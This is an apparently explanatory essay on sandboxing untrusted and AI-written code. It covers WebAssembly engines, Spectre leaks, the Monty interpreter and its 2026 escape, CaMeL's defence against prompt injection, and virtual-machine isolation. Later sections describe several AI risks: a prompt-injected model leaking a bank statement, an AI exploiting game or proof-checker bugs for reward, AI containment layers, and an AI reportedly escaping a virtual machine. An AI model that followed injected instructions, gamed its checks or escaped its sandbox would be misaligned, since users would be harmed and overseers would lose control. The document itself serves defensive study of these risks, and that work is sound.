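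Even a short checker is easy to get wrong if it has to decode Intel's instruction set, which has hundreds of instructions and many ways of encoding them. In 2012, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues published RockSalt, a replacement for Google's 32-bit checker. They described the permitted instruction sequences as patterns, generated most of the checker from those patterns, and proved that it accepts only programs that are safe under a formal model of the processor. They wrote fewer than a hundred lines of the checker by hand. RockSalt was also faster than Google's checker.

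The host still has to trust the model of the processor. Morrisett and colleagues tested theirs against real processors, since nobody can prove that a model matches a chip whose design is secret.

Google announced in 2017 that it would retire Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, which all the major browsers had agreed to support.

### Why a WebAssembly engine trusts its compiler

A WebAssembly program stores its data in a linear memory, an array of bytes numbered from zero. The program can refer to a byte only by its position in the array, and the engine adds the array's real starting address. Return addresses and the engine's own data are stored outside the array, so the program can't overwrite them. The program can call only its own functions and those the host supplies, so it can't open a file unless the host supplies a function for doing so.

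In the usual 32-bit version, a position is a 32-bit number plus a constant of up to 32 bits, so it is always less than 8 gigabytes from the start. On a 64-bit machine, an engine can reserve that whole range of addresses and leave the unused part unmapped. An access past the end of the array causes a hardware fault, so the engine doesn't need to check each address. This is a much larger version of Wahbe and colleagues' guard zones.

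A WebAssembly engine checks that a program follows the language's rules, then compiles it to machine code. Normally, nothing checks the machine code. In *Research Statement*, Johnson explains that compilers insert safety checks before they optimise, so the optimiser can move the checks or remove any that seem unnecessary. This makes programs faster but has caused serious vulnerabilities.

One such bug appeared in 2023 in Cranelift, the compiler in the Wasmtime engine. Suppose a program multiplies a 32-bit number by 8 and uses the result as a position in its memory. WebAssembly requires the result to wrap around at 2<sup>32</sup>, so 2<sup>31</sup> × 8 gives position 0. To save an instruction, Cranelift made the multiplication part of the processor's address calculation, which uses 64 bits and doesn't wrap around at 2<sup>32</sup>. The program would access an address 16 gigabytes from the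 start of its memory, far beyond the guard zone. The two critical flaws in Cranelift that came to light in October 2026 show that the problem persists.

### Tools that remove parts of the engine from the TCB

Several research groups have tried to avoid trusting the compiler or other parts of the engine. Johnson and colleagues built VeriWasm, which checks compiled WebAssembly, and WaVe, a runtime that handles programs' requests for files and network connections. In 2022, Bosamiya, Lim and Parno published two WebAssembly compilers, vWasm and rWasm. *A Language-based Serverless Function Accelerator* (Herbert and Guha, 2019) describes Containerless, which does something similar for short JavaScript programs that run in the cloud.

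| Tool | What it establishes | What people still have to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWasm | One compiled program stays inside its memory | VeriWasm itself, and the runtime that handles requests | A few seconds per check, with no effect on running speed |
| WaVe | Requests to the operating system respect the program's memory limits and permissions | The verification tools, the model of system calls, and the operating system | About as fast as ordinary runtimes |
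| vWasm | Everything it compiles stays inside its memory | The proof checker and the model of the processor | Slower programs than an optimising compiler produces |
| rWasm | The same, because it translates programs into safe Rust | The Rust compiler | Programs about as fast as those from ordinary compilers |
| Containerless | The compiler's output is safe Rust | The Rust compiler, and under 3,200 lines of validator and runtime | Handles more requests than containers do |

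VeriWasm is the closest to proof-carrying code, but nobody has to supply a proof. WebAssembly programs have such a regular structure that VeriWasm can check whether a program is isolated through many small checks on individual functions. It also works without changes to the optimising compiler, which Johnson considered essential because companies won't accept the slower programs that a verified compiler produces. Fastly, a cloud company, used VeriWasm to check that its customers' programs could not access one another's memory. But VeriWasm was built for the code produced by Lucet, Fastly's compiler at the time, so it needs more work when the compiler changes. Lucet's maintainers have since retired it in favour of Wasmtime.

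WaVe covers a part of the engine that VeriWasm leaves in the TCB. When a program asks to read a file, for example, the runtime passes the kernel an address and a maximum number of bytes. To keep the proof manageable, WaVe models only one effect of this call, which is that the kernel may write up to that many bytes starting at that address. The proof then has to show that this range is inside the program's memory. Johnson reports that the work also exposed dangerous ambiguities in WASI, the standard list of such requests. The work led to the removal of one of WASI's security mechanisms, a list of rights for each file, as redundant.

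rWasm and Containerless still require the person running the code to trust a compiler. Containerless has about as many trusted lines as the Princeton prototype, but that count excludes the Rust compiler, which is far larger than either system. Trusting the Rust compiler can still be worthwhile because many more people test it than test Cranelift. Containerless also avoids much of the difficulty of JavaScript. It frees all of a program's memory after each response, so it needs no garbage collector. If a program does something Containerless doesn't support, such as running a shell script, Containerless restarts it in an ordinary container. For programs that mostly wait for other services, Containerless handled 3.4 times as many requests as containers alone.

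None of these tools checks the output of a full JavaScript JIT compiler. Ebner's 2026 proof covers a JIT compiler, but only for a subset of the language. A host could instead compile a small interpreter such as QuickJS to WebAssembly and run the tax program in it. A memory error in QuickJS would then expose only QuickJS's linear memory, but the program would run more slowly than in V8.

### The code around the sandbox

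A sandboxed program has to receive data and return results, and the code that handles this is outside the region the checker protects. Johnson cites four bugs in Native Client from 2010 to 2012. Two let programs escape through operating system error reporting on Linux and Windows. A third revealed an internal address when control passed between the host and the program, and the fourth involved a system call with uninitialised arguments. A perfect checker would not have prevented any of them, because the program's own machine code could follow all the rules.

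Wasmtime has had similar problems. One bug left one program's data in memory that Wasmtime then gave to another. In 2024, its developers found that it blocked special Windows device names such as `COM1` but not the same names written with a superscript digit, such as `COM¹`. Windows treats both as the device, so a program could reach hardware that the host had not given it access to. Checking compiled code would not have caught this bug, because it was in the capability TCB.

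The code that switches between the host and a sandbox also affects speed. When Johnson and colleagues helped Mozilla confine C libraries in Firefox, most of the slowdown came from saving, clearing and restoring registers at each switch, not from the memory checks. They identified five conditions that let a program safely skip this register work, such as never reading a variable before setting it. A checker can confirm that the compiled code meets these conditions, and a switch then takes no longer than an ordinary function call. Firefox uses a version of this design.

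### A proof covers only the property it states

Appel and colleagues write that "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem". Memory isolation is a useful but narrow property. It does not stop a program from running forever, calculating a tax incorrectly or leaking information through its load on the machine.

Isolation also doesn't protect a program from its own bugs. The payment-reference attack from the previous section could still exploit a buffer overflow in a C program compiled to WebAssembly. The attacker couldn't reach the host but could change other data in the program's linear memory, including the tax due. Proof-carrying code can protect this data better if its policy includes type safety, because the checker then enforces boundaries between individual objects. A capability language needs this kind of protection, which requires a more complicated policy and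 a compiler that also outputs the information needed for the proof.

### Leaks through speculative execution

The proofs also depend on what the processor model omits. To save time, modern processors predict the result of a test in a program and carry on, discarding the work if the prediction was wrong. In the Spectre family of attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, a program extracts secrets from the traces that this discarded work leaves behind.

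Suppose two customers' tax programs share a process, and ordinary bounds checks keep them apart. One of them is hostile:

1. It reads its own table many times with valid positions, so the processor learns to expect the bounds check to succeed.
2. It then asks for a position that corresponds to a byte of the other customer's bank statement. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the byte.
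3. Still guessing, the processor uses the byte's value to choose one of 256 entries in another table, and loads that entry into its cache, a small and fast memory.
4. The processor finds that the check failed and discards the results, but the entry stays in the cache.
5. The program times a read of each of the 256 entries. The fastest one reveals the byte.

The Princeton model represents a processor as registers and memory, with no cache or speculative execution. In this model, the hostile program never reads the other customer's statement. The proof of safety is valid for the model, but the statement still leaks on a real processor, which has both.

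Masking gives some protection because the processor doesn't predict the results of AND and OR instructions, so even a speculative read goes to an address inside the region. But processors do predict where jumps and returns will lead, and a wrong prediction can send them briefly into the host's own code, which has no masks. Swivel, a WebAssembly compiler that Johnson helped to develop, generates code that resists these attacks. Taram, Rudek and colleagues list vulnerability to Spectre among the weaknesses of software fault isolation and propose a small addition to processors that would provide isolation within a process. Until such hardware is common, a host with secrets to protect from a hostile program should keep them in another process. This reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them, because the two processes may still share caches.

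### When to combine checking with a capability kernel

If the only aim is to keep programs out of one another's memory, a host can use either checked code or a capability kernel. Checking is more attractive if the programs call one another constantly, or if the host runs thousands of very short jobs and can't give each its own process. Checking also works on an ordinary operating system, so the host can keep its drivers and libraries. Johnson and colleagues worked with Intel on a technique that fits 16 times as many sandboxes into one process.

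A kernel has the advantage if the host can't recompile the programs or has to limit their memory and processor time. It also protects better against speculative leaks, and the host needs some kernel in any case. Johnson and colleagues found an easily exploitable bug in Tock, an operating system written mostly in Rust, that let ordinary programs on one type of processor read and write privileged memory. The bug was in Tock's interrupt-handling code, which programmers can't write in safe Rust.

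The accountancy firm from the previous section could use both. The kernel would give each customer a compartment, and inside it the tax program and the date library would each have a separate linear memory. The library could read only the dates that the program copied into the library's memory. Calling the library would take about as long as an ordinary function call, compared with hundreds of processor cycles for a message through the kernel. If the checker or the runtime failed, a hostile library could alter that customer's tax but not reach another customer's statement. A compiler bug would let the library alter the tax only if the checker also missed the bad code.

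The firm would have to copy data between the two memories, which is awkward for a library that exchanges complicated objects with its caller. A small capability language is still more convenient for that kind of library. Native Client also had an operating-system sandbox around the checked code, so the escapes of 2011 still left programs inside that sandbox.

seL4's developers used the same technique on the kernel itself. Instead of verifying the C compiler, they checked the code that it had produced.

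## Running code written by AI models

An AI assistant that has to add up some expenses or compare two files often writes a short program and runs it immediately. The tax program in the earlier examples had a human author, who wrote it once for many customers. A model writes new programs all day, and almost nobody reads them. Hostile text may also have shaped these programs, because a model may follow instructions hidden in an email or web page it reads. This attack is called prompt injection. And the model may be good at finding flaws. If a sandbox blocks one route to a file, the model can read the error message and write another program that tries a different route.

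### Why language rules need layers behind them

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) examines how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person at most tasks. The simplest approach is to rely on the rules of a programming language. A program with no calls to network functions shouldn't be able to open a connection, however capable it is.

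Babcock and colleagues argued that this isn't enough, partly because of memory errors and unsafe libraries. Even without either, a program could run a computation that makes the hardware fail, as attackers had already done with Rowhammer from inside a JavaScript interpreter.

They also explained why an AI might look for such flaws without any hostile purpose. Suppose developers train an AI only to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number that fits in its four bytes. The AI could use the same bugs to get that score. If the software around the game can record a larger number, the AI could score even higher by breaking into that software.

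They proposed nesting several barriers, so that an attacker must break through an inner one to reach the next one out. Detectors in the outer layers would watch for a breach, giving the developers a chance to shut the system down before the attacker gets any further. The AI's output could bypass these layers, for example by persuading an operator to do something or by hiding an attack in an image that another program then opens.

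In a follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) recommended using different kinds of barriers so that one flaw would not defeat them all. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products could contain a smarter-than-human intelligence, and they regarded containment as a way to test AI systems, not as a long-term solution to AI safety.

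Babcock and colleagues set out requirements for containing the AI itself. Most sandboxes for AI-written code contain only the program, while the model runs on other computers, so some of those requirements matter less here. Others still apply, including that the host can restore a clean state after each job and that two jobs on the same machine cannot communicate.

The 2016 paper also distinguished light, medium and heavy containment by how much effort each requires from the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as using a software library, and some recent sandboxes for AI-written programs are software libraries.

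### Monty, an interpreter with no access of its own

Monty is an interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. Pydantic, a company that makes tools for Python programmers, released it in early 2026 to run programs that models write. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a program running in Monty can't call native code, and it can't read a file or open a connection because the interpreter has no operation for doing so.

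The host can supply functions for the program to call. When the program calls one, Monty pauses and gives the host the function's name and arguments. The host runs the function and resumes the program with the result. If the tax program needs exchange rates, the host can supply a function that takes a currency and returns a number, and the program gets no other access to the network.

By default, the program has access only to the time and a source of random numbers. The host can freeze the clock at a fixed moment, which also stops the program from using it to time its own operations.

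This design removes most of the library from the capability TCB but leaves the functions that the host's programmer writes, which run with the host's full authority. Pydantic warns that a function that reads any path the program gives it provides unrestricted access to files, so the programmer has to check the arguments. The same kind of mistake let a user overwrite the billing file through Hardy's FORTRAN compiler.

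#### What Monty leaves out

According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, the subset has no generator functions, metaclasses or `del` statement, and programs can't define their own exception types or install packages. Pydantic left out the modules for network sockets, threads and starting other programs because they would breach the sandbox. It hasn't yet added some other modules, such as `enum` and `logging`.

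Models cope with these gaps better than people would. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* that a model can read an error message saying that classes aren't available and try again without them. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* reports the company's own benchmark, in which eight models worked on long tasks by writing programs for Monty that called the supplied tools. Seven succeeded at least 92% of the time, and none did worse than when it called the tools one at a time. But Pydantic chose the tasks, and they suit a language that mainly calls tools.

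The subset has grown quickly. According to an early summary from the podcast Talk Python, Monty partly supported four library modules, with three more on the way, and did not support classes, `with` statements or `match` statements. By November 2026, it had all three language features and 32 modules, though most of the modules were incomplete. Each addition makes Monty more useful but also gives a hostile program more code to attack. A new module without access to files or the network adds nothing to the capability TCB, but any part of it that Pydantic implements inside the interpreter adds to the safety TCB.

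#### How fast Monty starts

Pydantic's *Monty* compares the time that several sandboxes take to start and to run ten commands. The figures are Pydantic's own.

| Sandbox | Start and run `1 + 1` | Run ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Python in Wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container on the same machine | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Commercial sandbox service on another machine | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
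| Pyodide (CPython compiled to WebAssembly) in Deno, a JavaScript runtime | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The comparison favours Monty because its time covers only taking a worker from a pool that the application has already started, while the others start from nothing. In the second column, Monty also keeps the results of earlier commands, while the others rerun all those commands each time. If a developer kept a pool of containers ready too, Monty would probably still be the fastest, but by less than in the table.

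#### How somebody broke out of Monty

In April 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could escape from Monty on a public server and read either of two secrets. Somebody did it in less than 48 hours. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) describes the two mistakes behind the escape.

Rust normally guarantees memory safety, but programmers can mark parts of a program as `unsafe` and take responsibility for them. Monty's developers did this to let the interpreter change one Python object while reading another. Their code assumed that an object never changes its type. The second mistake was in the garbage collector, which starts from a list of objects known to be in use, follows their references, and frees everything it can't reach. Some objects were missing from that list. The attack combined the two:

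1. The program sorts a list, using a function of its own to decide the order.
2. While the sort is under way, that function makes the garbage collector run.
3. The collector doesn't know that the list is in use and frees it.
4. The program puts an object with contents of its choice in the same place.
5. The sort continues and treats the new object as the list.

From there, the attacker could run any code in the process. V8's developers had described the same pattern with their imaginary array function. Hewitt notes that without the `unsafe` code, the collector's mistake would probably have caused only a crash. Rust had reduced the amount of code that could cause a memory error, but the remaining code still made the attack possible.

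Pydantic added the missing objects to the collector's list and reviewed the other `unsafe` code. Hewitt admitted that the design still didn't prevent similar omissions. ExMonty, which lets Elixir programs use Monty, lists a "trial-deletion" collector among later changes. Such a collector works from reference counts and doesn't need a complete list of starting objects, so it should prevent this mistake.

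The contest also exposed an error outside the interpreter that no improvement to Monty's memory safety would have prevented. Several people found that they could write a file to the server's simulated file system and read it back in a later request, so one visitor could leave text for another. Colvin (2026), who also wrote the helper for simulated files, explains in *Hack Monty* that it "had such a bad interface that I misused it".

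Nobody escaped in the second round, which began at the end of May with a $10,000 prize. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The first round drew about 1.5 million requests from roughly 650 addresses, but Colvin (2026) concedes in *Hack Monty 2* that even this many requests don't cover everything an attacker could try. The prize was also small compared with the $175,000 one team won at a hacking contest in May 2026 for escaping the sandbox in Microsoft's Edge browser (Security Point Break, 2026).

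#### The move to a separate process

The first versions of Monty ran inside the host's process. Prefect, which helped pay for the second prize, observed that an escape from a sandbox embedded this way compromises the host. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* (August 2026) describes how Monty then moved to worker processes. If a program crashes its worker, the host keeps running and starts another. The host can also kill a worker that ignores its time limit. Pydantic (2026) says it made this change because nobody can make Monty fully crash-proof against hostile input. The Python and JavaScript versions can no longer run in the host's process, but the Rust version can.

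A worker process may not confine code the way a compartment in a capability kernel does. Pydantic says that Monty sets up no container, virtual machine or system call filter. The worker starts with an empty environment, so it no longer holds the kind of secret that the first attacker stole. But on an ordinary Unix system, an attacker who takes over the worker still has its ambient authority, which may include access to the user's files, unless the host removes that authority with something like Capsicum. Pydantic also sells a version that runs on another machine, so that an escape doesn't reach the application's computer.

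By default, a worker can serve 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, so a hostile program that took over a worker could see later users' data. The accountancy firm should set this limit to one, so that it could give each customer a fresh copy of a small runtime, as in the arrangement with many compartments. Workers start at about 2 megabytes, so a hundred workers would need roughly 200 megabytes plus their data.

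Monty was labelled "experimental" from the start. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, from August 2026, still called it "not ready for prime time", though several companies were already using it in production. By late November, Monty had reached version 1.7.0 and Pydantic had classed it as "Production/Stable", a label the company chose itself seven months after the escape.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

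Monty can't check whether a program is using its access for the right purpose. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email an accountant the amount of tax due, and the accountant's address is in a recent letter. The program written for this task needs to read the letter and send email. If the letter contains hidden instructions to send the user's bank statement to a stranger, a model that reads it might write a program that does so using only functions the host supplied.

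Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which describes a system called CaMeL. It uses two models and a restricted Python interpreter:

1. The first model sees the user's request but not the letter. It writes a program that finds the address, calculates the tax and sends the email.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When the program needs the address, a second model reads the letter and returns an email address. This model can't call any tools.
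3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from several others inherits all their labels.
4. Before the program sends the email, a security policy checks the labels. It might allow an address from the user's contacts and ask the user about an address that comes only from the letter.

The letter can still make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program, because the letter wasn't part of the first model's input when that model wrote the program. CaMeL's labels are called capabilities, but they are only notes attached to data and don't give access to anything.

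When a program running in Monty tries to send an email, the host receives the address and the message, but no information about where either came from. It can check that the address looks valid, but it can't apply a rule such as "never send data from the bank statement to an address found in a letter".

The labels also create more trusted code. A text function that returns the wrong answer is usually harmless in Monty, but in CaMeL, a function that returned the right text without its labels could cause a policy to approve something it should have refused. Every operation has to pass labels on correctly, which is easier to check in a small language. The interpreter also has to handle indirect leaks. If a program sends one message when the user's income is above £50,000 and another when it is below, neither message contains the income, but the choice of message reveals whether it is above £50,000.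 CaMeL has a strict mode that labels values according to the conditions that led to them.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for assistants that face prompt injection, compared with 84% for a system without its protections. CaMeL's developers released its interpreter as research code and warned that it probably has bugs. The interpreter is a Python program, so anyone who uses it as a sandbox also has to trust the CPython runtime.

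### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Many programs need more than a subset of Python. Pydantic itself recommends a container or a virtual machine for an AI agent that runs build tools, installs packages or works with a real file system. Coding assistants do all three, and nobody can predict which Linux programs they will run. A small interpreter can't replace Linux, so the host has to put a boundary around all of it.

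The three common ways to do this differ in what they place between the program and the host's kernel.

| Arrangement | What handles the program's system calls | What the host has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own Linux kernel | That kernel, and the software that sets up the container |
| gVisor | A second kernel, which Google wrote in Go and which runs as an ordinary process | gVisor, and the host's kernel behind it |
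| Firecracker | A complete Linux kernel inside a small virtual machine | The processor's virtualisation features, Firecracker, and the host's kernel, including KVM, the part that runs virtual machines |

Each container has its own files, processes and network connections, but all the containers share one kernel, so a bug in any system call that a program in a container can make may expose the whole machine.

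gVisor handles most system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. It adds trusted code, but it reduces the share of the host kernel's bugs that an attacker can reach. (In the earlier formula, L goes up and r goes down.) Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some don't run at all because gVisor doesn't implement everything in Linux.

A virtual machine puts the boundary below the Linux kernel that the program uses, so a program that takes over that kernel must still break through the simulated hardware. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, had about 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with more than 1.4 million lines for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. Firecracker is smaller because it simulates only a few devices. It also relies on KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines. Amazon reported that starting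 a program in a new Firecracker machine took 125 milliseconds.

The guest Linux and everything installed in it are outside the TCB for the host's files. A user can therefore give an AI agent a full Python installation, a compiler and thousands of packages without trusting any of them to protect the host. The user still depends on all of that software to protect anything valuable put inside the virtual machine, such as a password for publishing code.

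Skilled people have broken these boundaries. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) reports that, at a contest in May 2025, one team escaped from a virtual machine and another used a single bug to exploit NVIDIA's container toolkit. In 2026, one team again won the prize for attacking virtual machine software, while another ran out of time. In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported that an AI model had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. Network filters and any host tools that act on a sandbox's output also belong to the TCB because a flaw in either can give a confined program access that the sandbox denies.

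Developers of coding tools have begun to separate the agent from the commands it runs. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) introduces tools that run every command from agents such as Claude Code and Codex in a Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and network hosts that the user allows. The sandbox has three versions, built on WebAssembly, Apple's containers and QEMU. All three use the same protocols, so a user who loses confidence in one can switch to another and keep the same agent. Choosing the permissions is still difficult. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) calls it a "delicate balance", because people want to restrict their agents and also want them to do privileged things.

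### Adding up a column in two sandboxes

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the total of the third column of a bank statement, which lists amounts in pence. The model might write this program:

```python
total = 0
for line in statement.splitlines()[1:]:
    total += int(line.split(',')[2])
total
```

To run the program in Monty, the host reads the file and passes its text in as the variable `statement`, so the program doesn't need access to any files. The host sets limits on time and memory, freezes the clock and takes a fresh worker. Monty runs the program and returns the value of the last line, and the host checks that it is a whole number.

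To use a virtual machine, the host starts Firecracker with a Linux system that includes Python. It attaches a read-only disk that contains only the bank statement, and leaves out the network device. The program must first read the file into `statement`, and it prints the total at the end. The host reads the output, checks that it is a whole number and destroys the machine.

| | Monty | Firecracker |
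|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Guest Linux kernel | None | Not trusted |
| Simulated hardware and KVM | Not used | Trusted |
| Host's kernel | Trusted, but the program can't make system calls | Trusted, and reachable mainly through KVM |
| Code that passes in the file and checks the answer | Trusted | Trusted |
| Effect of a memory error in the Python interpreter | Control of a process on the host | Access to the bank statement, which the program already had |
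| Approximate time to start | 1 ms | 125 ms or more |

Monty is simpler for this job and involves much less software. But the program runs directly on the interpreter that has to be correct to confine it. To escape Firecracker, the program would need to break out of Python, take over the guest kernel and then find a flaw in the simulated hardware or KVM. Firecracker and KVM have also had years of attention from attackers, while Monty is less than a year old.

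If the host runs the Monty worker in a small virtual machine, a hostile program has to escape both, and they are different enough that one bug is unlikely to break both. The virtual machine adds little delay if the host starts it in advance. Willison did something similar within days of Monty's release by compiling it to WebAssembly.

Neither sandbox can check whether the total is right. If the model had read the statement first, a payment reference with hidden instructions could have led it to leave out a row. The host can avoid this by showing the model only the column headings, which are enough to write the program. CaMeL protects its first model the same way.

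### Whether AI review makes large code safe enough

AI models can also look for bugs in the sandboxes themselves, which might weaken the case for small code. A model can read a whole JavaScript engine, which few people have done, and reread it after every change. In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest in which teams built AI systems that found and patched vulnerabilities in widely used software. Trail of Bits (2025) came second with its system, Buttercup.

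Attackers have the same tools. SEC-bench, a set of security tests for AI, includes 103 bugs in V8. In SEC-bench's *OpenCode (v1.14.19) + Kimi K2.6 (high)* results, an agent based on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download produced working demonstrations of 12 of the bugs. One was a way around V8's heap sandbox, with a listed bounty of $20,000, and the attempt cost $5.32. Twelve out of 103 is a modest score, and demonstrating a bug is easier than building a complete attack. But newer models are considerably stronger, and an attacker can afford many attempts at that price.

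An AI review can find nothing wrong and still miss bugs. In May 2026, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine Monty, and Monty's limits on time, memory and recursion all appeared to work as advertised. In a bounty round that began about a week later, people reported cases where the resource limits didn't work properly. The bugs were minor, but they were in the part of Monty that the review had covered.

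The earlier formula, with the same invented figures, shows the effect a better reviewer would have. Suppose AI review removes a fixed share of the remaining bugs from both the small runtime and the large one of equal quality.

| Share of remaining bugs removed | Small runtime: chance of at least one way out | Large runtime: chance of at least one way out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | Nearly 100% |
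| 90% | 5% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 2.5% |

A very thorough review could make the large runtime reasonably safe, but the same review always leaves the small one safer. Until recently, the large runtime might have had an advantage because people had tested V8 far more than any small engine. Cheap AI review weakens that advantage because a small engine's developers can now get a good deal of scrutiny without a large security team. They could also review a small engine more often or more deeply than a large one for the same money.

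The table applies only if the bugs stay removed. Large runtimes change constantly, and each change can add bugs that somebody may exploit before the next review. Users also have to install the fixes. When models can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, a host that updates once a month is exposed for most of the month.

AI also makes small runtimes easier to write. Lack of time or money kept E's developers from finishing ENative and from writing new libraries, and a model can now write much of that code. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison (2026) released another small sandbox, which combines a compact version of Python with WebAssembly. He calls it "vibe-coded", a term for code that an AI wrote and a person did not read closely. Such code is a weak foundation if nobody has checked it. A small amount of code is easier for a person or another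 model to check, and using an existing WebAssembly engine as the outer barrier reduces how much depends on the new code.

### What machine-written proofs change

A formal proof could do more than a review, because it covers every possible input. The main obstacle has been the work a proof takes, even for a kernel as small as seL4. AI models can now write long formal proofs. As with proof-carrying code, a small program can check them, so nobody has to trust the model.

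Heiser estimates that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If this still holds when a model does the work, a hundredfold reduction in effort would extend proofs to systems with specifications only ten times as large.

People also have to read the specification, and its length depends on the property to be proved. "The program never reads or writes outside its own memory" is a short specification, even for an engine with a million lines of code. A machine-written proof of it, together with a model of the processor, could take most of the engine out of the safety TCB. This is the best hope for continuing to use large, fast runtimes. Ebner's proof for a small engine with a JIT compiler shows that the approach works at that scale, but nobody has yet done it for an engine like V8.

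The capability TCB is harder to verify. A specification that Java's library gives out no improper access must define proper access for every function that can open a file, load a class or inspect another object. A model can write that specification, but someone still has to decide whether it matches what the users want. The work grows with the number of such functions, so a library with few of them keeps its advantage. Trying to prove Monty memory-safe would have exposed the flaw in sorting. Catching Colvin's mistake with the simulated files would also have required somebody to specify that visitors must not be able to leave files for one another.

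Proof checkers need to be small as well. A careless person who writes a false proof is unlikely to find a bug that makes the checker accept it, but a model rewarded for every accepted proof might, just as the AI in Babcock and colleagues' example would exploit a bug in Super Mario. The Princeton project's checker and specification were 2,668 lines in total, which several people could read in full. If machine-written proofs replace trust in millions of lines of runtime, the checker and specification will need more careful reading than any other part of the system.
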